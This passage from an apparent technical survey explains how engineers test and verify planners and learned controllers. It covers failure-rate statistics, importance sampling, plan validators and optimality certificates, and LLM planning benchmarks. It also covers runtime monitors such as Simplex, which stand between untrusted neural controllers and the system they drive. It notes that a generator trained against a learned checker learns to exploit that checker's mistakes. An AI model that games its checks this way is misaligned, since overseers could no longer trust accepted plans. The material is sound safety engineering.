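However, this guarantee is much weaker than a proof. An error of 0.01 is acceptable when a policy crashes in 20% of runs, but it is too large to distinguish a policy that crashes once in 1,000 runs from one that crashes once in a million. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes 100 times as many runs. If none of the 18,445 runs fails, the calculation for failure-free trials gives a better upper bound on the failure rate, about 1 in 6,150.

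The estimate is also an average over the starting states in the test. Suppose a policy always fails from one starting state in 10,000 and never from the others. Its average failure probability is 0.01%, and there is a 16% chance that none of the 18,445 runs begins in the bad state. A proof covering all starting states would give a worst-case failure probability of 100%. Engineers can estimate the probability separately for each starting state they care about, but for 1,000 such states, with 18,445 runs for each, about 50 of the estimates could be wrong by more than 0.01. Being 95% confident in all of them at once would require about 53,000 runs per state.

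Proofs that bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state have no sampling error, but computing them often doesn't finish even for small networks. For a larger policy, an estimate is often the only result engineers can get. Marzari and colleagues list the probability of rare events over long runs among the problems that neither proofs nor estimates handle well.

### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

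When failures are rare, most ordinary simulation runs are uninformative. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) gives the relative variance of the estimate from N runs as (1 − p)/(pN), where p is the probability of failure. If p is one in a million, reducing the standard error to 10% of p takes about 100 million runs.

*Importance sampling* makes the dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Each run gets a weight,

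w = (probability of the situation in reality) / (probability of the situation in the simulation),

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose the depot's road is icy on one trip in 1,000, and engineers simulate 1,000 trips, half of them on ice. The truck crashes on 100 of the 500 icy trips and on none of the dry ones. The raw failure rate of 10% is far too high because ice is much more common in the simulation than on the real road. To correct for this, each icy run gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, which is the real frequency of ice divided by its simulated frequency. The corrected estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 1 in 5,000. Without the weights, the failure rate would depend mostly on how often the engineers chose to simulate dangerous conditions.

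A biased simulation can also miss an unexpected danger. Each dry run in the example has a weight of nearly 2, so a single crash on a dry road would multiply the estimate by 11. The weights can become very large if the simulation almost never produces a situation that is common in reality. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) prevents this with a mixture that always includes some of the original distribution. If a tenth of the runs come from that distribution, no weight can exceed 10.

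*Subset simulation* splits a rare failure into stages. A collision with a probability of 1 in a million might be split into six stages, such as ever smaller gaps between two vehicles, each with a 1 in 10 chance of following from the one before. Under ideal conditions, 1,000 runs per stage estimate the collision probability with a relative standard error of about 23%. Ordinary simulation would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision, instead of 6,000. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), engineers in the driving industry report already using similar techniques but say scenarios with many variables remain a major difficulty.

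Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely ways a system can fail, but does not estimate the failure rate. It trains a second policy, an adversary, to disturb the system. The adversary gets a higher reward for causing a failure and for using disturbances that are likely to occur. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a well-known early application, which looked for the most likely paths to a mid-air collision between aircraft equipped with a prototype avoidance system.

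*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the simulated scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The paper compares ordinary random sampling with adaptive stress testing and with a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to generate varied examples, here of noise that leads to collisions. The two learned methods each had 1,000 training runs first.

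| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

Only the first row directly measures the planner's failure rate. With no collision in 2,000 runs, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.15% in this scenario with this noise. The 94.6% shows how well the adversary had learned to cause collisions, using noise much less likely to occur than the diffusion model's. Reweighting the adversary's results to estimate the failure rate would also be impractical, because most of its collisions followed one pattern and it would hardly ever produce the other kinds.

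The collisions are still useful for finding faults. Warner and colleagues classed four of the diffusion model's nine collisions as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it could, and attributed the other five to the planner. This probably undercounts the collisions the planner caused. On average, the required braking exceeded the truck's limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, and a planner that reacts too late will also reach a point where braking can't prevent a collision.

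A search that finds nothing doesn't provide a guarantee either, as *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) points out, because it doesn't cover every scenario.

### Setting a safety margin from past errors

Statistics can also help a planner allow for bad forecasts. *Conformal prediction* uses a record of past forecast errors to set a safety margin, without assuming anything about how the errors are distributed or how the forecast works.

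Suppose the depot has records of 99 drives, each with the forecast time and the actual time. An engineer subtracts the forecast from the actual time for each drive and sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, the margin is the 90th error in the list. If that is 12 minutes and the forecast for the next drive is 30 minutes, the scheduler allows 42 minutes.

This works because, if the next drive comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th error on the list. In general, with n past errors and a permitted miss rate of α, the margin is the error whose position on the list is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

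Conformal prediction sorts n past errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin, where α is the allowed miss rate. That position can't exceed n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. A margin with 95% coverage needs at least 19 past errors, and one with 99.9% coverage needs at least 999. A miss rate of 10⁻¹² would require almost a trillion, so conformal prediction does not remove the need for data.

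The coverage is also an average. If it snows on a fifth of days, a margin that always holds on dry days but only half the time in snow has 90% coverage overall. The guarantee applies to one drive at a time, so to cover a route with ten stops, the engineer should treat each past route as a single example and use its largest error.

The more serious difficulty is that a planner uses the forecasts to choose its actions. The ten plans from earlier all cost 100, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. Adding a margin of 12.8 to the estimate covers the true cost of any particular plan 90% of the time. But the planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate, and the margin covers that plan only if it would have covered all ten, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

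Engineers could calculate the margin from the errors of chosen plans only, but with the new margin the planner may choose different plans, whose errors may also differ. People can also react to the planner's choices. If a delivery robot learns from its records that pedestrians keep out of its way and starts to drive closer to them, they may move less predictably. The conformal guarantee requires that the new case come from the same source as the old ones, but a policy, as Marzari and colleagues put it, "actively shapes the state distribution it encounters".

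One remedy is to widen the margin after every miss and narrow it slightly after every success. This can keep the long-run share of misses close to the target even when conditions change, but it doesn't limit the chance of a miss on any particular drive, which is a problem if one miss means a collision.

### The simulator is also a model

Nearly all of these methods depend on a simulator, and Teichteil-Koenigsbuch says that work on robustness can't go without one. An estimate from simulation is only as good as the simulator's agreement with reality. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real world assign to any event. Then

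real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + d.

If d could be as large as 1 in 1,000, more simulations can't support a claim that the failure rate is lower than that. Engineers need real trials to reduce d, and the number they need grows in the same way as before. For example, 299 real landings without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 1%.

The Remote Agent's deadlock is an example from a real mission. On the ground, the races between its two tasks had been harmless thousands of times. That would have been good evidence that a deadlock was very unlikely only if the races had been independent trials under flight conditions.

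Simulators can also make a system look worse than it is. For example, the driving planner Mosaic's collision rate on the nuPlan benchmark drops from 1.4% to 0.5% when collisions caused by faults in the benchmark are left out. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that some researchers report failure rates without evidence that these reflect what would happen on a real road.

Warner and colleagues assumed a limit on the noise in the truck's sensors instead of measuring it, which would have been expensive and specific to one set of hardware. They argue that a truck whose sensors stay below this limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one. The argument is reasonable for the size of the errors, but not for their pattern over time. Their model draws a new error at every moment, while a real sensor might place a car two metres too far away for several seconds in a row.

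Speeding up a simulator can add another source of error. Teichteil-Koenigsbuch suggests training a neural network to replace the slow calculations of aircraft performance. That would make it practical to simulate millions of landings, but the network would itself be a learned model, and a planner that searches for good outcomes could choose plans that look good only because of the network's errors.

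Records from real roads don't remove the need for simulation either. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a program that monitors a self-driving car and can intervene. If the program brakes and no accident follows, the record doesn't show whether braking was necessary, because braking changed what happened next. Engineers have to simulate what the car would have done otherwise, and the result depends on the simulator. Salako and Muhammad also show that records that list failures without their type, such as false alarm or missed hazard, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to be cautious.

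## When is it enough to check the plan instead of the planner?

Proving that a planner almost never fails can take billions of trials, but a depot about to send out one truck only needs to know whether today's plan works. If a program checks each plan before anyone carries it out, the planner doesn't have to be reliable, so it can be a neural network, a language model or a buggy search program. If a plan fails the check, the planner has to try again, which takes time, but the truck never follows the bad plan.

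In this arrangement, an untrusted *generator* proposes plans and a small, trusted *checker* accepts or rejects them. In *LeanPlan*, a language model writes proofs and Lean checks them. A simple program can likewise check Marabou's proofs about neural networks. Engineers have to trust only the checker, which is usually much shorter than the generator and changes less often.

### Checking a three-action plan

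The standard plan validator for PDDL is VAL, which Howey and Long described in 2003 as the automatic validation tool of the International Planning Competition. Rossetti, Tummolo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing GPT-based Planning Policies by Model-based Plan Validation*, set out how a validator works:

1. Start in the task's initial state.
2. Check that every precondition of the next action holds in the current state. If one doesn't, reject the plan.
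3. Otherwise, apply the action's effects to get the next state, and return to step 2.
4. After the last action, accept the plan if the goal holds, and reject it if not.

Suppose package A has to go from the depot to the customer, and a language model proposes three actions. Unloading at a place requires the truck to be there and the package to be in the slot.

| Action | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
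| load A into slot 1 at the depot | truck at the depot ✓, A at the depot ✓, slot 1 free ✓ | A is in slot 1 |
| drive to the customer's | truck at the depot ✓ | the truck is at the customer's |
| unload A from slot 2 | truck at the customer's ✓, A in slot 2 ✗ | rejected |

The first five preconditions hold, and the sixth fails. A person skimming the plan could easily miss this, because each action looks sensible by itself. The failed precondition shows the engineer where to look, and changing slot 2 to slot 1 makes the plan valid. If the plan had stopped after the drive, every precondition would have held, but the validator would have rejected it at step 4 because A was still on the truck.

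### Why checking is cheap

The 11-action plan for four packages has 23 preconditions and four goal facts, so a validator looks up 27 facts. The 119-action plan for forty packages takes 279 lookups, while a planner has about 475 trillion arrangements to search. A good planner visits only a tiny fraction of them, but every known planning method takes exponential time on some tasks.

Checking a plan takes time proportional to its length, and plans can be very long. The shortest solution to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs has 1,048,575 moves, and a validator has to step through all of them.

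A program can check a schedule in a similar way. In a job shop, it sorts the operations on each machine by starting time, then confirms that each one ends before the next begins and that each job's operations happen in the right order. For 1,000 jobs on 1,000 machines, these two checks take just under two million comparisons once the operations are sorted. The sorting takes several million more, but an ordinary computer can do all of it in seconds. By contrast, the number of possible orders for the jobs on just one machine has 2,568 digits.

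At the depot, a checker would confirm that the 9:00 run reaches the customer before 9:45, that the truck is back in time for the 10:00 run, and that neither run carries more than two packages. It would use the forecast driving time of 30 minutes, so it would accept a schedule that fails if the drive takes 50 minutes.

### What a valid plan leaves open

VAL accepts both the depot's 11-action plan and its 15-action plan. Accepting the longer plan shows that the task can be done in 15 actions, but not that it takes that many. When a generator returns no plan, the validator has nothing to check, so it can't determine whether the generator stopped too early or the task is impossible.

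*EgoVine* (2026), a training method that builds rule-based worlds from real videos, uses a checker that replays a proposed sequence of actions from a saved state. If the checker accepts the sequence, that proves the task can be done in that world. When a limited search finds no working sequence, the task may still be possible unless a separate proof rules it out.

Checking a plan establishes only the properties that were checked, so a planner that claims more, such as optimality, has to supply more evidence. Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023), in *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*, point out that bugs can produce wrong results even when the algorithm is correct on paper. They propose that the planner return a *certificate* with its plan, which is evidence that a separate program can check. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) divides the work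 between two programs. A validator such as VAL confirms that the plan works and calculates its cost. An optimality verifier then reads the original task, that cost and the certificate, and confirms that no plan with a lower cost exists.

The certificate describes which states a plan could reach at which cost, and it may err only by including too much. With one package to deliver and every action costing 1, a complete certificate fits in a small table:

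| Package | Truck | Reaching this state costs at least |
|---|---|---|
| at the depot | at the depot | 0 |
| at the depot | at the customer's | 1 |
| in the truck | at the depot | 1 |
| in the truck | at the customer's | 2 |
| at the customer's | at the customer's | 3 |
| at the customer's | at the depot | 4 |

The verifier doesn't need to know where these numbers came from. It checks three things:

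- The starting state has the value 0.
- No action leads to a state whose value is more than 1 higher than the value of the state before it.
- Every state that satisfies the goal has a value of at least 3.

Each action adds 1 to the cost and at most 1 to the value in the table, so the cost of reaching a state is never below its value. The three-action plan is therefore optimal. If a bug in the planner had put a 5 in the last row, the verifier would have rejected the certificate, because driving back from the customer's would raise the value from 3 to 5.

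A table for a realistic task would be far too long. The 2025 method therefore uses *pseudo-Boolean* proofs, whose statements are linear inequalities over variables that are either 0 or 1, so one statement can cover many states. It also adopts five requirements from Mugdan and colleagues. The verifier must never accept a false claim, and every optimal plan must have a certificate. Producing the certificate must add only reasonable overhead, and checking it must take polynomial time in the size of the task and the certificate. Many kinds of planner must also be able to produce one. These requirements don't limit the certificate's length, so checking a very large one could still take a long time.

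A certificate that no plan exists can be simpler because it doesn't have to account for cost. It describes a set of states that includes the starting state but no goal state, and that no action leads out of.

For example, in the faulty depot model, where unloading a package doesn't free its slot, the certificate could be the set of all states in which the packages waiting at the depot outnumber the free slots by at least two. The starting state is in this set, with four packages and two free slots. Loading at the depot lowers both numbers by one, and no other action reduces the difference. At least two packages are therefore always waiting, but the goal requires that none are. A verifier would rightly accept this certificate, since the task is impossible in the model. The real truck can make the delivery, so the certificate would help the engineer by ruling out the search program as the source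 of the problem.

### Checking a single decision

A learned policy gives one action at a time, so engineers may want to check just that action. Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues (2025), in *Is This a Good Decision?*, call an action optimal in a state if some lowest-cost plan from that state begins with it. If action a leads from s to s′, this means that

h\*(s) = c(a) + h\*(s′),

or, in the terms used for policy testing, that the decision's loss is zero. Such a check can find the wrong decision in a run that took longer than necessary, and it can do the same for a supposedly optimal planner that has returned a plan that costs too much. It could also help a planner answer a user who asks why it didn't choose a different action.

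The obvious method is to run A\* twice, once from s and once from s′, and compare the costs. Often the second search can stop early. Suppose the depot's truck has loaded one of four packages, and the policy chooses to drive away. A known plan reaches the goal from the current state in 10 actions. Once the second search proves that at least 10 actions remain after the drive, the total including the drive is at least 11, so the decision was wrong and the search can stop without finding the exact cost.

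Eisenhut and colleagues do better with a single search from s. The program tags every state whose best path found so far begins with the action under test, and breaks ties in favor of tagged states. If the first goal state the search selects is tagged, the action is optimal. The program can stop sooner if all or none of the states waiting to be explored are tagged, because the answer can then no longer change.

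The evaluation used 1,589 competition tasks, with two possible first actions chosen at random for each, giving 3,178 questions. The new method, which runs a single search, answered between 1,616 and 1,648 of them within 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory, depending on the heuristic. Running two plain searches one after the other answered between 1,507 and 1,572. With one of the heuristics, the new method took less than a tenth of a second to answer each of 106 questions that ordinary A\* either needed at least a minute to answer or failed to answer.

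However, nearly half of the questions remained unanswered. Checking that an action is possible takes a few lookups, but checking that it is the best one can require solving the whole task. In the worst case, checking one action is as hard as deciding whether a task has a plan, even if the engineer already knows that a plan exists. Eisenhut and colleagues therefore suggest checking a policy on states from smaller tasks.

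### Plans written by language models

Language models did badly in early tests of planning. PlanBench, which Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, became a common benchmark. In a 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan but can help with planning in "LLM-Modulo" frameworks, where a model proposes plans and external programs check them.

The claim that language models can't plan is now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they have since updated with newer models. The tasks include stacking blocks, making sandwiches for children with allergies, and coordinating planetary rovers. They are much harder than PlanBench's block-stacking tasks, which have at most five blocks and need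 at most 16 steps. The new tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps.

Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. A task counted as solved only if VAL accepted the plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

Corrêa and colleagues also repeated the test after replacing every action, fact and object name with a random string. In the depot, "load" might become "xq7v" and "truck-at" might become "b3kn". This doesn't affect a conventional planner, because the logical structure stays the same, but a language model can no longer use what it learned about trucks in training.

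| Planner or model | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional) | 234 | 234 |

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced valid plans for 68% of the normal tasks and 64% of the disguised ones. It solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, a winner at the 2023 competition, but that lead is small given that each task was attempted only once. The gap also varied greatly between domains. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 sandwich tasks, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of the rover tasks, compared with 31.

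Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning and found that, despite the disguised names, it consistently recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It may therefore have benefited from similar tasks in its training data. But it lost seven tasks in total in the domains it recognised and seven in the others, so recognition probably doesn't explain most of its success. The count for a single domain is also noisy, since Gemini 3 Pro solved more block-stacking tasks with disguised names than with normal ones (39 against 35).

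Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. The longest was a 1,729-step plan by GPT-5 for moving passengers between floors in a lift. LAMA solved every lift task in at most 1,438 steps, so GPT-5's plan was at least 291 steps longer than necessary. VAL correctly accepted it, because the test required only valid plans. Corrêa and colleagues know of no method using only a language model that guarantees an optimal plan.

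These results strengthen the case for the plan-checking part of LLM-Modulo. For 115 of the 360 normal tasks, even the best model gave no plan that VAL accepted. When a sound planner fails, it returns no plan, but a language model can return hundreds of plausible steps with a mistake in the middle. Checking those steps takes very little computation compared with producing them. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run, while the conventional planners typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core.

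### Checking while the plan is being written

A validator can also reject a bad action as soon as the generator proposes it. Rossetti and colleagues tried this with PlanGPT, a small GPT-2-style network trained separately for each domain on solutions to 70,000 problems, with up to four plans per problem. The original PlanGPT generated a complete plan before the validator checked it, so if an early action was impossible, the work of generating the rest was wasted.

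The new version develops ten partial plans side by side. Whenever one gains a complete action, the validator checks it, and the program sets the action's probability to zero if it is impossible. In one example, the network gives a 40% probability to picking up a red block that has a yellow block on top of it, and 30% to picking up the yellow block. Without the validator, the program would choose the red block and the plan would fail. The validator rules out that action, so the program picks up the yellow block and continues.

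The share of problems solved rose in all eight domains, each tested on more than 6,000 problems. The largest gain was in a logistics domain, from 63.7% to 79.5%. In a floor-painting domain, the share rose from 96.6% to 100%. In most domains, the checks added four to five seconds to an average of about ten seconds per plan.

None of the plans contained an impossible action any more, but some still failed to reach the goal. In the logistics domain, the number of such plans rose from 1,126 to 1,360. Checking preconditions ensures that each action is possible but doesn't direct the plan toward the goal. For example, a truck can drive back and forth between the depot and the customer indefinitely without violating a precondition.

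A planner can also take over when the network gets stuck. In *Integrating Classical Planners with GPT-Based Planning Policies*, Tummolo, Rossetti and colleagues (2025) pass PlanGPT's invalid plans to LPG, a conventional planner that can repair them. They report that the combination produced significantly better results than either program alone.

### The Perseverance drives

No PDDL model describes the surface of Mars, so the engineers who sent Claude's routes to the Perseverance rover in December 2025 needed a different kind of checker. They had to check the routes before the drive began because, as Anthropic notes, a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, which by then has already acted on its previous instruction.

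Claude had to produce *waypoints*, which JPL defines as fixed locations where the rover starts a new set of instructions. Tech Briefs reports that the model first identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a continuous path with waypoints along it. It wrote them in Rover Markup Language, the format human drivers use, according to R&D World.

The engineers then ran the commands through JPL's virtual replica of the rover. *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) says that they verified over 500,000 telemetry variables, the quantities the rover reports about itself, to ensure the instructions were fully compatible with its flight software. This checks the rover very thoroughly but reveals little about the ground. If the simulated sand were firmer than the real sand, every value could look right and the rover could still get stuck,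 as its predecessor Spirit did in soft soil in 2009. At least one of the engineers' minor changes, at the narrow corridor between sand ripples, concerned the ground rather than the rover.

Perseverance completed both drives, on 8 and 10 December, but it also evaluated routes for itself along the way. *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* describes NASA's video of the second drive, which shows the alternatives the rover evaluated, and JPL's map draws the planned and actual routes as separate lines. The simulation, the engineers and the rover's own navigation could each have caught a bad waypoint, so the safe arrivals don't show how good Claude's waypoints were before these checks.

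### What the model leaves out

Like the virtual rover, a plan validator can only reject what its model forbids. VAL would accept the impossible nine-action plan if the model marked loaded slots as free, and an overweight load if the model omitted weight. It would also accept a useless plan if the task file put the truck in the wrong place.

A generator that tries to optimize its plans makes such gaps more dangerous, because a plan that breaks a rule missing from the model often scores better than one that follows it. With the faulty depot model, an optimal planner would choose the nine-action plan every time, and it could supply a certificate of optimality that the verifier would accept. Checking the plan is enough only if engineers have separately validated the planning model. This validation is especially important if a language model wrote the planning model.

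The model may also be correct but too coarse. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robots that handle objects, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn that a valid plan can still lead to unsafe movements or to contact errors from which the robot can't recover. For example, "pick up the glass" may be a valid step, but the plan doesn't specify how hard to squeeze. They recommend keeping formal guarantees apart from statistical and experimental evidence. VAL's result is a formal guarantee about the model. Showing that the robot will pick up the glass without breaking it requires separate evidence, from trials or checks during execution.

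### When the checker is learned

For many robot tasks, nobody can write the model or the list of constraints. It is hard, for example, to define a properly folded shirt in PDDL, so developers often train a network or ask a language model to judge the result. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robot policies, including some that rely on people or written rules.

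They compare verifiers by *availability* and *credibility*. Availability is higher when verdicts are cheap, early and frequent. Credibility is how much a high score reveals about whether the robot did the task well. Across the field, they find that one falls as the other rises:

| Who or what judges | Availability | What limits its credibility |
|---|---|---|
| A person | expensive and infrequent | people can be subjective or inconsistent |
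| A written rule or formal specification | cheap, once the state is known | the rule, the state estimate and the physical assumptions must fit the task |
| A trained model | cheap and frequent | the model must be accurate on cases unlike its training data |
| The policy's own signals, such as its uncertainty | almost free | the signal describes the policy, not the task |

An engineer can use a written rule to calculate by how much a plan satisfies or breaks it. If a robot's gripper must close within 0.25 metres of the table, closing at 0.20 metres satisfies the rule by 0.05 metres, and closing at 0.30 metres breaks it by the same amount. The engineer can recalculate that margin by hand, whereas a network's score of 0.8 for a folded shirt is a prediction that may be wrong.

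When the checker can be wrong, the reliability of an accepted plan also depends on the generator. Suppose a learned checker accepts 95% of good plans and 5% of bad ones. If 68% of the generator's plans are good, only about 2% of the accepted plans are bad. On harder tasks, where just 5% of the generator's plans are good, half of the plans accepted by the same checker are bad. With an exact validator and a correct model, no accepted plan would be bad in either case.

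Trying again also becomes risky with a learned checker. If the checker wrongly accepts 5% of invalid plans and its mistakes are independent, it has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of 20 plans proposed for an impossible task. VAL could check a million plans for the same task and reject them all. Training the generator to get high scores from a learned checker is even riskier, because it rewards plans that exploit the checker's mistakes, much as a planner's search exploits the errors of a learned model.

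Wan and colleagues found that researchers test verifiers in three ways: measuring their agreement with human labels, measuring the performance of policies trained on their scores, and searching for inputs that they score wrongly. Agreement with human labels is the easiest to measure, but a fixed set of labelled examples won't contain the unusual plans that a generator later produces.

Some checkers judge a video that a world model has generated, instead of a real run. If the video shows the robot succeeding where it would really have failed, even a perfect judge will give the wrong answer. The survey describes evaluations that use people to check for this. One of them also trains a model on the people's ratings to cover videos that nobody has time to watch.

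Small language models are not yet dependable checkers either. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether candidate answers to planning questions were valid, and the models were right 50% of the time on average. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity was right 66% of the time, so that activity contained some information about validity that was not reflected in the models' answers. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the tracking of individual actions, which is most of what a validator does. They did little to improve the models' ability to work out which states are reachable, which is needed to prove that no plan exists. The largest models tested had 27 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to models like Gemini 3.1 Pro.

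A learned component can still save work if the system lets it reject plans but never approve them. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) describes a planner designed this way for tasks where some facts are unknown at the start. The planner stores observed and predicted facts separately. A confident prediction can rule out a candidate plan, but the final check uses only observed facts and what follows logically from them. At the depot, a network might predict that a package hasn't arrived yet, and the planner would drop the plans that need it. But the truck couldn't leave to deliver a package until someone had scanned it.

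If the final check is sound and the initial facts are correct, Qu shows that

P(the plan works) ≥ 1 − (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ),

where each ε is the largest probability that one of the n later observations is wrong. With ten observations that are each wrong at most 1% of the time, the plan works with a probability of at least 90%. The network's error rate doesn't appear in the formula. Its mistakes can make the planner discard a plan that would have worked, so the depot may send a truck late or not at all, but they can't get a bad plan approved.

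## What can be caught while the system runs?

A delivery plan can pass every check and still fail because the truck drops a package or a car pulls out in front of it. A learned policy doesn't produce a complete plan to check. Engineers therefore add programs that monitor the system while it runs and intervene if something goes wrong. These programs can only change what the system does next, so they have to intervene while the system can still reach a safe state.

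### A capable controller and a simple backup

The *Simplex architecture* has three parts:

- an advanced controller, such as a neural network, that performs well but that nobody has proved safe;
- a backup controller that is simple enough for engineers to prove safe;
- a monitor that normally leaves the advanced controller in charge and switches to the backup when the system gets close to danger.

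*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares pairing an advanced controller with a backup to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the backup doesn't have to do the advanced controller's job. For example, a network could drive the depot's truck to the customer, with a backup that can only brake to a halt.

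A second copy of the network would be a poor backup because it would make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that such shared faults are common in learned components and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces them.

### Why the switch has to come early

The monitor must act while failure can still be prevented. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller could stop it in time.

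Let d be the distance to an obstacle, v the truck's speed and b its deceleration under full braking. The truck needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so the backup can prevent a collision only if

d ≥ v²/(2b).

States that meet this condition are *recoverable*. The truck needs 22.5 metres to stop from 15 metres per second if it decelerates at 5 metres per second squared.

Switching at exactly 22.5 metres would be too late, because the monitor checks the truck only at intervals. If the interval is t and the truck can accelerate at a, it may travel vt + ½at² before the next check and reach a speed of v + at. The monitor can leave the network in charge only if the truck will still be recoverable then, whatever the network does:

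d − (vt + ½at²) ≥ (v + at)²/(2b).

If the monitor checks every half second and the truck can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, the truck could travel 7.75 metres and reach 16 metres per second before the next check. It would then need 25.6 metres to stop, so the monitor has to switch if the truck is within 33.35 metres of the obstacle.

If the monitor used the 22.5-metre rule and the truck was 30 metres from the obstacle at one check, the network would stay in charge and could accelerate. If it did, the truck would be 22.25 metres away at the next check and would hit the obstacle at about 21 kilometres per hour even under full braking.

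*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the same precaution in general terms. Engineers shrink the set of recoverable states by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and the length of a time step. Sensor errors and slow brakes require a larger margin. On a wet road where the truck can decelerate at only 3 metres per second squared, the monitor would have to switch at about 50 metres, so a monitor set for dry roads would switch too late. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the safety guarantee does not hold if the real system differs significantly from its model.

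The stopping formula identifies recoverable states in advance, but for complicated systems this may be impossible or may leave out many safe states. The monitor can instead simulate the backup from the current state at every check. The simulation has to end in a state where the system can safely remain, such as a standstill for a truck, a holding circle for an aircraft or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. Longer simulations are more sensitive to small errors.

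*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that such run-time checks can replace the advance proof that the backup is safe. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

A cautious monitor also limits what the advanced controller can do. If engineers can only prove that the backup works from 50 metres, the monitor has to switch there even on a dry day. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this limitation by working out the safe region for the current conditions and choosing among several backups. In the paper's tests, a mobile robot with a controller trained by imitation stayed safe even when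 the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

After a switch to the backup, someone has to decide when the advanced controller may take over again. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup stays in charge for good in the traditional design. The paper's own design returns control to the advanced controller, a neural network, and retrains it to make fewer unsafe choices.

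### A rescue over Arizona

The US Air Force has used a similar system on F-16 fighters since autumn 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over if the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

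The rescue shows that a backup can work in a real emergency without a model of what the main controller will do. But the main controller was a person, and one rescue doesn't show how often the system would fail. A learned controller might also need the backup far more often, because pilots rarely fly towards the ground, while a network trained to fly fast and low might constantly operate close to the limit.

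### Blocking risky actions

A *shield* leaves the policy in charge but blocks any action whose risk is too high, so that the policy has to choose another.

Suppose the depot has six packages. Each trip with two packages drops one with an independent probability of 0.04, while trips with a single package are safe. The depot will accept a risk of at most 0.10 of dropping anything during the whole job. The risk over n full trips is 1 − 0.96ⁿ:

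| Full trips | Risk of at least one drop |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.115 |

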